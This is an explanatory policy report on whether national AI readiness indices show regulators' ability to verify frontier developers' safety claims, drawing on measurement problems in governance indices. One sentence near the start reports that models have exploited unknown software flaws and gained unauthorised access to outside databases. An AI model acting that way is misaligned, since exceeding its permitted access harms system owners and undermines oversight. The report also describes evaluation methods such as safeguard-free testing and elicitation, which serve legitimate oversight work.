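# Measuring National Regulatory Capacity for AI: What Readiness Indices Show About Regulators' Ability to Verify Developers' Safety Claims

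## What regulatory capacity is, and what it means to verify a safety claim

Regulatory capacity is the combination of legal powers, staff, money, technical means and independence that lets a public body carry out and enforce rules. Several organisations now try to measure something close to it for artificial intelligence (AI) through readiness indices, which score countries on how prepared they are to use or govern AI. Regulators have the narrower task of deciding whether to believe the claims that companies building advanced models make about the safety of those models.

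In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. The developer tells a regulator that the model cannot give meaningful help with a serious cyberattack and attaches a forty-page report. According to the report, the developer's engineers had the model try to break into a simulated company network fifty times, and it succeeded twice. They also found that the customer version refuses nearly every request for help with hacking.

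A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards keep a risk below a stated level, or both. Regulators have good reason to take such claims seriously. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a study of California's frontier AI law, that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

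### Four degrees of checking

At a minimum, the regulator can read the report. A competent reader would notice that the engineers tested whether the model could attack a network alone, while the claim is about help to a person. She could also calculate that two successes in fifty is 4%, and that an attacker who can try fifty times at that rate has about an 87% chance of getting in at least once, if the tries are independent and the real network resembles the simulated one. Whether that amounts to "meaningful help" depends on a threshold the developer set for itself. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) makes this point about frontier developers generally, arguing that they decide what "safe" means, what makes a test conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. After this first degree of verification, the regulator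 knows what the developer claims and whether the argument is coherent, but not whether the fifty attempts went as described.

To find out what the developer did, the regulator can demand the underlying data: the full record of every attempt, the instructions the model received, the settings, and any runs the report left out. Suppose the records show that in thirty of the forty-eight failures, the software stopped the model because it had reached a limit on the number of steps. The reported 4% success rate would then mean little, because a real attacker would let the model continue. The records might also show that the engineers made 120 attempts and reported only fifty. With these records the regulator knows what the developer did, provided they are complete, which it has to take on trust.

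The third degree is to re-run the developer's tests. The regulator's own staff, or a contractor, put the same model through the same fifty attempts and count the successes. Three successes would be consistent with the developer's two, because with a sample this small the true success rate behind "two in fifty" could lie anywhere between roughly 0.5% and 14% (a 95% confidence interval). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, includes such re-runs in the second of its four levels of assurance. It argues that an audit at that level can catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, though the auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. In the cyber case, the regulator would know that the reported result is real but not whether the test was any good. If the simulated network had unusually strong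 defences, or the engineers gave the model poor tools, a re-run would reproduce the fault.

The regulator chooses the question only at the fourth degree, where it designs and runs its own tests. It picks the target network, the tools and the time allowed, and it keeps the details from the developer, who might otherwise train the model to pass. It asks for a version of the model without the refusals, to learn what an attacker could do after getting around them. It also tries to draw out the model's full ability through better instructions, better tools or further training, which is called elicitation. It could test the claim as the developer worded it by giving two groups of moderately skilled people the same network to attack and letting only one group use the model.

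A positive result from such a test is close to decisive, because repeated break-ins with the model's help refute the claim. A negative result is weaker, since it shows only that these testers, with this access and this much time, did not find the ability. Brundage and colleagues give a sample finding from a three-week audit through ordinary remote access: "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". They warn that an audit of that depth would miss abilities that only sophisticated elicitation brings out. A regulator's own hurried test may therefore establish less than a patient re-run with access to the company's records. The four degrees track who controls the evidence, but how much confidence it deserves also depends on time, access and skill.

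Verification means checking a safety claim with evidence or tests that the developer does not control. Re-running the developer's tests and designing new ones both count, but reading its report does not. Demanding its data partly counts, because the regulator chooses what to ask for but the developer produced the data. Some writers, such as Brundage and colleagues, use the word more loosely, for any confirmation that a specific claim is true. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines it as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another, and lists human audits, tamper-resistant software records, monitoring built into chips, and whistleblower protection as methods. The board insists that developers' self-reporting does not replace outside verification. It adds that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models directly, because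 methods for understanding how models work internally are not yet good enough. Regulators therefore have to check a claim like the one about cyberattacks mostly through records and the model's behaviour, rather than by looking inside the model for the ability to hack.

### The parts of regulatory capacity

In *Even Giants Need a Club*, the political scientists Bach and Newman (2005) say that a jurisdiction has regulatory capacity if it can formulate rules for its market, monitor whether companies follow them, and enforce them. In the cyber case, formulating means writing a rule about dangerous cyber abilities, monitoring means finding out whether the developer's model breaks it, and enforcing means acting on a violation. The four degrees of checking are all forms of monitoring.

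Bach and Newman argued that market size, the standard explanation, does not fully explain why some jurisdictions get their rules adopted abroad. The United States long dominated international securities regulation, while Europe had far more success in exporting its rules on personal data. They argued that regulatory capacity varies by field as well as by place, and that governments build it over time to address the problems of the day. If that is right, a country's good record in banking or privacy supervision is only weak evidence of its capacity to regulate AI, since a privacy regulator may have excellent lawyers but nobody who can build a simulated network.

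For checking a developer's claim, capacity breaks down into seven parts.

| Part | What the regulator needs in the cyber case | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A law that makes dangerous cyber abilities its business | It has no standing to ask |
| Power to compel | A right to demand records and the model, with a penalty for refusal | It sees what the developer chooses to send |
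| Staff | People who can build an attack test and interpret the results | It cannot tell a weak test from a strong one |
| Money | A budget for salaries, contractors and months of work | It tests rarely, or lets the developer pay |
| Computing | Processing power, or paid use of the model, for a large number of runs | Its samples are too small to settle much |
| Model access | The right versions, including one without refusals | It learns about the safeguards and little about the ability behind them |
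| Independence | Freedom from the developer, and from ministers eager for its investment | Outsiders have reason to doubt a favourable finding |

Audits are expensive for a small agency, though the cost is trivial for a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the next level $1 million or more. Computing alone can account for much of that. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, used about $400,000 worth of model access to investigate an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), an article on the California State Senate's site. OpenAI supplied the access free of charge, and the model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. METR's conclusions may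 well be right, but it relied on the company under investigation to cover the cost and supply the model, and a regulator in that position would struggle to convince sceptics. Public computing is one way to avoid this dependence, because a government that owns a lot of it can support independent testing directly, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*.

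Staff may be harder to find than money. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a paper on how the European Union's AI Act applies to AI systems that act on their own, compares the staffing of public authorities with that of METR, which employs thirty people and works almost entirely on one family of risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) records that when the state consulted the public on frontier AI policy, several respondents doubted it had the technical expertise to regulate AI, and a few doubted that meaningful oversight was viable at all. These are the opinions of people with interests in the outcome, but the worry is reasonable, because a regulator with full legal powers but no engineers could obtain a developer's records and be unable to interpret them.

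### Regulators, safety institutes and certifiers

Governments often spread these parts over several bodies, which is one reason why a country can have some of them and lack others.

A regulator can give orders and impose fines. In the cyber case, it could require the developer to hand over its records, hold back the release and pay a penalty for misleading statements. Since August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Having these powers does not mean it has the staff to use them. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that enforcement of the EU AI Act ultimately depends on the authorities' resources and expertise, and finds the shortage of staff particularly acute for AI agents.

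A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models, often without any power to regulate them. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-known example. The OECD's catalogue of AI policies lists its work as research, model evaluation and international coordination in *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). Such an institute might run its own attack tests on a developer's model, find that twenty out of fifty succeed, and report this to the developer and the government, but it could not stop the release. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reached much the same view,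 according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), and wants a dedicated regulator with the power to compel access. Even that power would have limits, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, and the committee regards them as outside Britain's jurisdiction.

A standards body defines what a proper test looks like, and an accreditation body certifies that a testing firm is competent to carry one out. California is setting up an accreditation system. CIO Dive reported that its governor signed two bills in September 2026, one on outside organisations that assess AI models and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first of these assessment organisations. If a certified firm had written the forty-page report, the regulator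 would know that its authors were qualified and met the state's rules on independence, but it would still be reading someone else's document and would have learned nothing directly about the model.

### What a readiness index is

An index starts from single measured items, called indicators, and usually combines them into a composite score, one number per country. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades governments in tiers, uses some typical indicators. Its assessors ask whether a permanent body is responsible for AI governance, whether a dedicated budget is public, and whether an audit body has published an inspection report since 2024. These inspections cover the government's own governance and use of AI, so a country could satisfy that indicator even if nobody in its government had ever examined a developer's model.

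Most indices measure much more than regulation. The OECD's combines research and development, infrastructure, governance, accessibility and the policy environment. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes from this design that readiness is "a composite capacity problem", which no single law or programme can solve. The indices' breadth suits ministries that cite their rank in national strategies, development agencies looking for countries that need help, and researchers and journalists who want a quick comparison.

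Regulators can also assess themselves. *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* helps a regulatory organisation identify where its capability falls short at each stage of its work. It assesses a single organisation, whereas an index scores a country. The ability to check the cyber claim belongs to a particular body and its staff, and a country's score may or may not be closely related to that ability.

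The difference has begun to matter because lawmakers are including verification in their plans. California's frontier AI law follows an approach that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies have the authority to check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Under such a law, a regulator that can only read what it receives has to trust the company's claims without verifying them. The question is therefore whether a high score on the indices shows that a country's regulator could do more than read the forty-page report.

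## What the main readiness indices ask about regulators

The best-known readiness indices mostly measure how well a country can use AI. The Portulans Institute's survey *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) classes the Government AI Readiness Index and the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s AI Preparedness Index as measures of development and adoption, and the Global Index on Responsible AI as a measure of governance and responsibility. An adoption index can treat regulation as a condition for benefiting from AI, like fast broadband, whereas a governance index has to look at what the rules cover. Both kinds of index can be compiled without finding out whether a regulator can test a model.

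### Indices built around adoption

The Government AI Readiness Index has the widest coverage, with 195 countries in its 2025 edition. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) produced that edition, the eighth, for Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that advises governments. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The new one addresses a broader question: "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" One reason for the change was that governments also have to limit the harm AI does. The index therefore treats regulation as one of several things a government does to help the public benefit from AI.

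The index has 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and then six pillars. Each pillar's weight can be worked out from the published scores. With the weights in the table below, the six pillar scores reproduce the overall scores of the United States, France, Britain, Brazil and Estonia to within a hundredth of a point.

| Pillar | What a government or country needs to score well | Implied weight | Highest score |
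|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | A national vision for AI, resources behind it, international cooperation | 10% | Australia, Britain, Egypt and Serbia, 100 |
| AI Infrastructure | Computing power, supporting technology, good data | 25% | United States, 91.77 |
| Governance | Clear principles, public-sector practices that promote them, an adaptive environment for compliance | 15% | Ireland, 94.57 |
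| Public Sector Adoption | Government trials of AI, digital services | 15% | Estonia, 99.63 |
| Development and Diffusion | A mature AI industry, skilled people, wide use | 25% | United States, 88.16 |
| Resilience | Management of social, economic and environmental effects, preparation for security risks | 10% | Denmark, 90.01 |

Infrastructure and industry make up half of the total. Britain ranks third overall and gets 13.8 of its 77.75 points from Governance. With a Governance score of zero, it would still have ranked 33rd.

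The "Policy Capacity" pillar measures planning rather than regulatory capacity. A government scores well by having a vision for AI, committing money to that vision and working with other countries. Egypt and Serbia have perfect scores, while Switzerland has 39. These scores don't show that Egypt's regulators are better placed than Switzerland's to examine a model.

The Governance score is more relevant to checking safety claims. Iida and colleagues deliberately allow for different approaches, since some governments write a legal framework for AI and others pursue similar goals through soft law, meaning voluntary guidance and standards. In East Asia, their report contrasts South Korea, whose AI law carries heavy fines, with Japan, which has relied on guidance and a central coordinating body. South Korea scores 90.73 on Governance and Japan 80.46. This gap, whatever its cause, makes a difference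 of about 1.5 points in the overall score. Allowing for both approaches is reasonable in an index about public benefit, because guidance may well work for many uses of AI. But the power to compel developers matters a great deal for checking their safety claims, and soft law does not provide it.

The Governance scores do not seem to track power over frontier developers. Ireland ranks first, followed by the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway. The United States scores 82.50, behind 26 other countries, including Argentina, the Philippines and Viet Nam, although its authorities have far more direct reach over the leading developers. Ireland's rank is also weak evidence about Irish regulators, because in the European Union the Commission's AI Office holds the power to examine the most general models. Ireland can therefore have strong rules even if no Irish authority has that power.

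The report cites safety institutes as signs of progress on AI risk. Its regional chapters note that the four top-ranked East Asian countries either belong to the international network of AI safety institutes or have a national institute, and that Kenya is the network's only member in sub-Saharan Africa. Kenya ranks 68th in the world overall but 18th on the Resilience pillar. Membership may have helped its Resilience rank, but joining a network requires much less than testing a model. Denmark ranks first on Resilience, ahead of Britain, which has an AI Security Institute. This is less surprising given that the pillar also covers jobs and the environment.

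The regional chapters also show what kind of evidence the assessors had. For sub-Saharan Africa, Iida and colleagues count 13 countries whose AI strategies include a commitment to monitor risks, and four whose strategies set out a detailed method for assessing them. These indicators are based on documents, or nearly so. They distinguish vague promises from detailed plans, but they don't show whether anyone has used the methods. Governments can also submit evidence themselves. The Oxford Insights website had a page for this in late October 2026, when the 2025 edition was still the latest one listed.

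Individual ranks call for some caution. Oxford Insights published the 2025 edition in December with incorrect scores and replaced it in January 2026. In *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, Cruz (2025) reported the ranks from the first version, which placed the Philippines 49th, China sixth and South Korea eighth. In the corrected version they are 43rd, eighth and fifth. Iida and colleagues believe that even their corrected score for China is too low, because its government discloses little about its initiatives.

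Comparisons with earlier years are even less reliable. *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023) used an older design with three pillars, for government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. Spain rose from 31st in 2024 to 13th in 2025 and China from 23rd to eighth, but the index's question and structure changed between those editions. Spain also launched a national AI supervisory agency in the meantime, and the ranks don't show how much of its rise came from the agency and how much from the new method.

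The IMF's AI Preparedness Index has even less to do with AI regulators. It uses 2023 data to compare how well 174 economies could absorb AI into work and production. Its four dimensions are digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Scores run from 0 to 1. Singapore came first with 0.80, followed by Denmark with 0.78 and the United States with 0.77. Advanced economies averaged 0.68 and low-income countries 0.32.

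The IMF's regulation and ethics category is general: it covers whether a country's legal framework adapts to digital business models and whether its governance is strong enough to enforce rules. For adaptability, the Fund uses a World Economic Forum survey in which business executives rate how fast the law keeps up with developments such as e-commerce and financial technology. This indicator predates most AI regulation. A country with efficient courts and flexible commercial law could score well without having an AI authority. Britain's decision to set up an institute with the staff to attack-test a model would not change its score unless it improved executives' opinion of British commercial law.

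The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) measures the state as a user of AI. Its Digital Government Index has an AI component, which, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*, assesses how well central governments are prepared to use AI strategically and responsibly. The scored questions fall under several headings:

- national strategies for AI in government, and how openly governments drew them up
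- guardrails, such as oversight bodies and ethical advisory bodies
- transparency about the algorithms that public bodies use
- the extent of AI use in government operations, policymaking and public services

Oversight here means oversight of the government's own use of AI. Suppose a welfare ministry uses software to flag suspicious benefit claims, and an ethics board reviews the software before it goes live. The country deserves the credit it earns for the board, because such systems can do serious harm when unchecked. But the board has no authority over a company releasing a frontier model.

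Governments report these indicators themselves in an OECD survey. The OECD also asked them qualitative questions about AI, and used the replies as background and examples without scoring them. The OECD's *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re-usable Data Index* (2026) gives the 2025 results as composite scores and by dimension. Germany and the United States did not take part. Their absence is an inconvenience when comparing public services, but the lack of US data is a serious gap for anyone interested in frontier developers.

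### Indices built around governance

The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation based in South Africa, produces the Global Index on Responsible AI. It measures how far governments have committed to responsible AI and acted on that commitment. The second edition covers 135 countries with 38 indicators and 68,138 data points, or about 505 per country. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) groups the indicators under five dimensions, including trust and safety. They cover subjects such as children's rights, labour protections, environmental impact, cybersecurity, human oversight, and safety and security.

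Unlike the adoption indices, this index has assessors look first, for each policy topic, at whether a government framework exists and how good it is, and then at evidence of government action. Action can mean carrying out the framework or, where a government has none, a separate initiative. A law that requires developers to assess dangerous abilities would count as a framework. A public body's use of that law to examine a model could count as action, at least in principle. But so could a training course for civil servants or a public consultation, and a country's score would not show which of them had earned the credit.

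A separate indicator records credible evidence that a government has itself deployed AI in ways that seriously threaten human rights, the rule of law or democratic governance. The indicator is unusual among the indices because it counts conduct that a government would rather not report. According to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, a summary of the 2026 results, the researchers found such evidence in 35 of the 135 countries. The finding bears indirectly on regulators' independence, because a government that misuses AI has some reason to keep its regulators weak. A regulator that cannot stand up to government ministries may also struggle to stand up to a large developer.

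The results on binding law are more directly useful. In the richer countries of the Global North, the average number of topics with a government framework rose from 8.2 to 11.1 between the two editions. Countries of the Global South accounted for 203 of the 306 new cases, so frameworks are spreading widely. But the EU-Africa Chamber also reports that 78% of framework cases in the South are non-binding, against 42% in the North. That leaves only 22% in the South and 58% in the North that could give a regulator any power to compel. These figures are upper limits on the share that could help a regulator verify safety claims, because a binding framework on children's rights or labour protection may not cover a developer's test records. In the same summary, the Chamber describes AI safety and security as one of the fastest-growing areas of governance, with much of the activity concentrated on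 technical safeguards. That could help verification if it means testing, but it could also mean guidance telling companies to secure their systems.

The AGILE Index, from a research team around Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, measures how well countries govern AI relative to how far they have developed it. The team started the project in 2023 and released the first edition, which assessed 14 countries, in February 2024. *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) assesses 40 countries, chosen to span income levels, regions and stages of technological development, using 43 indicators in 17 dimensions. Its four pillars are the level of AI development, the environment for governance, the instruments of governance and their effectiveness. The index covers far fewer countries than the Government AI Readiness Index, which covers 195, so researchers can look more closely at each one.

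The index covers regulators mainly under its instruments pillar, which includes AI legislation and national governance bodies. The evidence comes from several kinds of source, including policy documents. The effectiveness pillar may not cover enforcement, because governance can be effective in many ways that don't involve examining models, such as earning public trust or participating widely in international forums.

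The same team's more specialised index, *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), scores countries on their cybersecurity, AI safety incidents, AI safety laws and frameworks, research output, international participation and preparation for existential risks. Its only item under national institutions is "National AI Safety Institutes/Networks/Labs/Consortiums". This item refers more plainly to bodies that test models than any other in this group of indices. Britain's AI Security Institute, which runs its own attack tests, would satisfy it, but apparently so would a consortium of universities that has never had access to an unreleased model. Research output is also a weak guide to public bodies, because the publications and patents may all belong to companies and universities.

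UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology produces a report on one country at a time and does not rank countries, so it is not strictly a readiness index. UNESCO published it in 2023 to help governments carry out its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, and dozens of countries have taken it up. Its questions, some quantitative and some open, cover five dimensions: legal and regulatory, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technological and infrastructural. Local experts typically gather the answers with the government's cooperation, and the finished report includes recommended next steps for the country. Chile was among the first to complete one and drew on it when updating its national AI policy in 2024.

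UNESCO's legal questions concern whether a country has AI laws or policies, data protection, access to information and similar safeguards. The questionnaire concentrates on how AI affects citizens, which is understandable because few of the countries involved host a frontier developer. Unlike a composite score, a country report can record, for example, that a data protection authority has four technical employees and no budget for more. Whether it includes such details depends on the country and the people involved. A reader comparing thirty regulators would have to go through thirty reports and would probably find this information in only some of them.

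### Powers, staff, access and testing, item by item

Suppose two countries have identical AI laws, strategies and data protection rules. In one, the regulator employs twenty engineers, has a right to use models without their safeguards, and tested five of them last year. In the other, two lawyers read the reports that developers send in. Other things being equal, the IMF index and the OECD's AI component would give both countries the same score. The Government AI Readiness Index might score them slightly differently if the first regulator also counted as a safety institute, and so might the AGILE team's safety index. The Global Index on Responsible AI is perhaps the most likely to count the five tests, as evidence of government action. A UNESCO report might describe the difference in words.

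All of these would be indirect signals, which a country could produce without testing anything. One of the newer assessments, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, at least includes joint evaluations with other countries among its 130 most detailed indicators.

The table shows whether each of the six instruments covers four things a regulator needs in order to check a safety claim. "Probably not" means that an instrument's stated topics suggest it has no such item but don't rule one out.

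| Instrument | Legal power over developers | Technical staff at a public body | Access to models | Record of testing a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | Indirectly: credit for AI rules, with soft law as an accepted alternative | Probably not: skills in the country as a whole | Probably not | Indirectly at most: its report notes safety institutes and membership of their network |
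| IMF AI Preparedness Index | No: adaptability of the law and general enforcement | No: skills in the workforce | No | No |
| OECD Digital Government Index, AI component | No: oversight of the government's own AI | Probably not | No | No |
| *Global Index on Responsible AI* | Indirectly: existence and quality of frameworks | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly, as one kind of government action |
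| *AGILE Index 2025* | Indirectly: AI legislation and governance bodies | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not; the team's separate safety index records whether an institute, network, lab or consortium exists |
| UNESCO Readiness Assessment Methodology | Indirectly: existence of AI laws and policies | Probably not as a standard question, though a report may discuss it | Probably not | Probably not |

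## How self-reports, opinion surveys, documents and averaging affect the score

Someone compiling an index would have trouble finding the twenty engineers in the hypothetical country whose regulator tested five models last year. She could ask the government, survey people who deal with the regulator, or read the country's published documents. The government would probably include the engineers in its answer, and their work might improve the survey results slightly. They would not appear in the laws and strategies, which are identical to those of the country with two lawyers. She would then have to turn her findings into a number and average it with dozens of others.

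### What governments say about themselves

A self-reported indicator comes from the government that the index is assessing. Governments know things that outsiders can't easily find out, such as how many engineers a regulator employs, what it spends on computing, and whether it has run unpublished tests. They may therefore be the best source on a regulator's ability to check safety claims, but they also have the most to gain from a good score.

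A government can answer a survey truthfully and still overstate its capacity. A ministry with two lawyers and a statistician on loan could reasonably say that it has "technical staff overseeing AI". The OECD's survey of digital government suggests that the wording of a question matters a great deal. All 36 member countries in the results reported at least one guardrail for AI in government, and 30 reported an institution responsible for governing it. But only 14 said that they require a risk assessment before a system goes live, and only 11 said that they audit systems afterwards. If an index had measured only whether countries had any guardrail, all 36 would have received full marks.

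These answers concern governments' own use of AI, but they are mildly encouraging about the reliability of self-reports, because twenty-five governments could have claimed to audit their systems and did not. Respondents probably exaggerate less when questions are narrow and factual, especially if they expect somebody to check their answers.

Governments may also decline to answer, as Germany and the United States did in 2025. A compiler can then leave the country out, give it zero or estimate a value. Leaving it out is the most honest choice, but it lets a government that expects a poor result avoid one by not taking part. There is no sign that Germany or the United States declined for this reason. Answers also go out of date. The OECD's 2025 results describe 2023 and 2024, before many of the relevant provisions of the EU's AI Act applied, and a regulator that hired its engineers in 2025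 would get no credit for them.

### What people think of the rules

Perception-based indicators come from opinion surveys. The IMF's methodology note, *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, labels ten of the index's 29 listed indicators as surveys of perceptions. These include both entries under regulation and ethics: the executives' rating of the law's adaptability, and a combined entry on government effectiveness and "voice and accountability", roughly how far citizens can hold their government to account. The Fund's labels support an objection by Guite (2024) in *Responsible AI Readiness Index*, an IMF statistics presentation by an Indian government economist, that this part of the index rests mainly on perceptions and takes no account of existing laws.

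Unlike laws, opinions can reflect practice. An executive who has waited three years for a court ruling knows how slow the courts can be, which she could not learn from the civil code. But respondents need relevant experience, and hardly any executives have watched a regulator test a frontier model. Most would have to answer questions about AI regulators based on their general impression of the government.

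Survey respondents may also mean different things by the same answer. In *What Is Governance?*, the political scientist Fukuyama (2013) points out that experts filling in a survey have no settled concept of good governance to apply. He notes that corruption surveys don't distinguish a bribe that takes 10% of a deal from one that takes 50%, which does far more damage. Similarly, one executive might call an AI regulator effective because it is strict, and another because it approves products quickly. A developer might even give its highest rating to a regulator that leaves it alone.

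Research suggests that the IMF's scores largely track long-run development. In *Beyond the AI Divide*, a World Bank working paper, Mandon (2025) tested 67 historical, political and economic variables as predictors of a country's score. Life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy, all measured in 1960, were among the most reliable. This is reasonable for an adoption index, since rich and well-educated countries probably can absorb AI better. The IMF advises readers to treat the index as indicative, because it includes perception-based indicators, and not to use it for ranking.

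### What is on paper

Researchers score document-based indicators using published laws, strategies and official records. Anyone can look up the source and dispute the score, which is an advantage over scores based on opinion. Guite proposed an alternative index based on AI documents published online, covering 175 countries. Nearly half of the countries scored zero for national AI laws and policies. In his charts, Britain and France share the top score for national AI regulation, although the EU's AI Act covered France and Britain had no general AI law. He acknowledges that implementation may differ from policy.

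A document that proves a rule exists seldom proves that anyone uses it. The Portulans Institute lists this as a limitation of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which it says measures stated commitments and policies and depends on available self-reported data. The index's assessors also look for government action, but they need some record of it, and a regulator that tests models may have good reasons not to publish one. If its engineers found that a model could break into hospital networks, publishing the details might help attackers. The most useful tests could therefore be the hardest for an outside assessor to give credit for.

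Document scoring also penalises governments that publish little, and perhaps those that publish in languages other than English. The Government AI Readiness Index suggests that China lost points because it published little. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025), which compares seven AI indices, argues that assessors miss much of what Uruguay and Brazil have done because the records are in Spanish or Portuguese. In its regressions, Latin American and Caribbean countries score about 13 points lower on the Global Index on Responsible AI than other countries with similar incomes, and about nine points lower on the Government AI Readiness Index. Language could explain part of this gap, but so could weaker governance, and Levy Yeyati accepts that the region really does lag.

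He also mentions anecdotal evidence of an opposite problem. Several Latin American governments have published AI strategies, often in English, to become more visible in the indices, even when they had almost no budget to carry them out.

### Copying the form of a regulator

Development economists call this behaviour "isomorphic mimicry", a term borrowed from the sociology of organisations. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, use it for institutions that adopt the form of successful institutions elsewhere (what they look like) but fail to perform their function (what they do).

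The paper's explanation is that a public body needs legitimacy, which it can gain either by doing its job well, which is slow and uncertain, or by pointing to its resemblance to respected bodies abroad. If donors and other outsiders reward the resemblance, managers have little reason to try to improve performance, and staff are safest following the rules. The country can then stay in what the paper calls a capability trap, with constant reform and hardly any improvement.

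In the Solomon Islands, an international mission spent millions of dollars on a modern courthouse. The courts used it twice in its first year, while the backlog of cases stood at 800 and was growing. In India, researchers found in 1996 that 48% of rural teachers were absent in the states they surveyed. A national programme then raised school budgets, trained teachers and improved buildings. When the researchers returned in 2008, enrolment was up and many buildings were better, but preliminary figures still put the absence rate at 48%.

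Donors' assessment of Mozambique's public finances revealed a gap between rules and practice that a single overall grade would have concealed. The country had rewritten its laws and installed an advanced information system, and by the donors' criteria its financial management was stronger than that of every African country except South Africa and Mauritius. But the assessment had separate indicators for rules on paper and for practice, and Mozambique averaged a B on the former and a C on the latter. Officials in the ministries complained that the new system demanded skills they lacked and that nobody had asked them what they needed.

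The equivalent for AI would be a safety institute with a director, a website and a seat in an international network, but no engineers and no access to unreleased models. It would satisfy most indicators of whether an institute exists. Pritchett and colleagues also warn of "premature load bearing", in which governments or donors give a new organisation tasks far beyond its ability, and the resulting failure discredits it. A legislature would take this risk if it asked such an institute, in its first year, to verify a frontier developer's claims, because the institute could do little more than read the developer's report and approve it.

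The theory is hard to apply to new regulators, because every one is mostly form for a while and a single year's score can't distinguish one that is still hiring from one that never will. The evidence that countries stay in capability traps is also rougher than the case studies. The paper rescales ratings of state capability so that Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10. Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008, sixty years after independence, so its average gain was 0.025 points a year. At that rate it would need another 300 years to reach Singapore's level. But the ratings are subjective, so they have the weaknesses of opinion surveys.

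### Four things to measure

Fukuyama defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, and he compares four approaches to measuring it. The table's middle column applies each approach to an AI regulator.

| Approach | What it would record about an AI regulator | Fukuyama's objection or caution |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Whether it recruits on merit and follows formal rules | Good procedures may not lead to good results |
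| Capacity | Its budget and the training of its staff | Money can be wasted, and capacity varies between agencies |
| Output | Whether fewer people come to harm from AI | Much else besides government affects the result |
| Autonomy | How far ministers dictate the details of its work | Hard to define, and expert surveys handle it badly |

Fukuyama rejects output measures altogether. School results, for example, depend heavily on pupils' families and friends as well as on schools. The problem would be worse for AI, since a country might have no serious incidents simply because it has no frontier developers. A regulator largely controls how many models it tests, so that number is less affected by outside factors. But Fukuyama also objects that measuring schools by test scores encourages them to teach to the test, and a regulator judged by the number of models it tests could similarly raise its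 count by running shallow tests.

Fukuyama prefers to combine capacity with autonomy. He argues that too little autonomy leaves officials constrained by detailed instructions, that too much lets an agency escape political control, and that the best level rises with capacity. On this view, a regulator with twenty good engineers should choose its own tests, while one with two lawyers might do better with a fixed checklist. An indicator that simply rewarded independence would not account for this difference.

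Fukuyama also doubts that one number can describe a whole state. The World Bank's governance indicators put China in the 60th percentile for government effectiveness in 2010, and he questions what that figure could mean for a country whose agencies and local governments differ so much. He points to researchers who measured capacity separately for more than 300 federal agencies in Brazil. Measuring agencies separately fits Bach and Newman's finding that regulatory capacity varies by field, and it suggests that an index should score the body that would check a developer's claims. But Fukuyama concedes that the full set of data he wants may not exist for any country.

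### Pressure on a ranking

Accurate information can still become an inaccurate score if someone pressures the people who process it. The best-documented case is Doing Business, the World Bank's annual ranking of countries by how easy it is to run a business there. According to the Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), the ranking covered 190 countries and drew on about 490,000 data points a year. A team of about 60 staff and consultants sent out questionnaires, put the answers through three layers of review and circulated a draft within the Bank.

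In June 2020, members of the team reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The auditors interviewed 15 staff, nine of whom said they had been pressured, directly or indirectly, to manipulate data. Eight of those nine said they had done so. They had not reported it at the time because they feared retaliation. Five of the nine irregularities had gone through all three layers of review. In the 2020 edition, a senior manager changed the scoring method for one indicator late in the process, which altered the overall ranking. The Bank's management later defended the change as technically sound but accepted that it had come too late and with too little consultation.

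The World Bank's corrections were modest. Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reported that China should have fallen to 85th in the 2018 edition instead of staying at 78th. Saudi Arabia should not have been the most improved economy in the 2020 edition, and Azerbaijan should have been among the ten most improved. The United Arab Emirates would have stayed 16th with a slightly lower score, according to the Taipei Times (2020).

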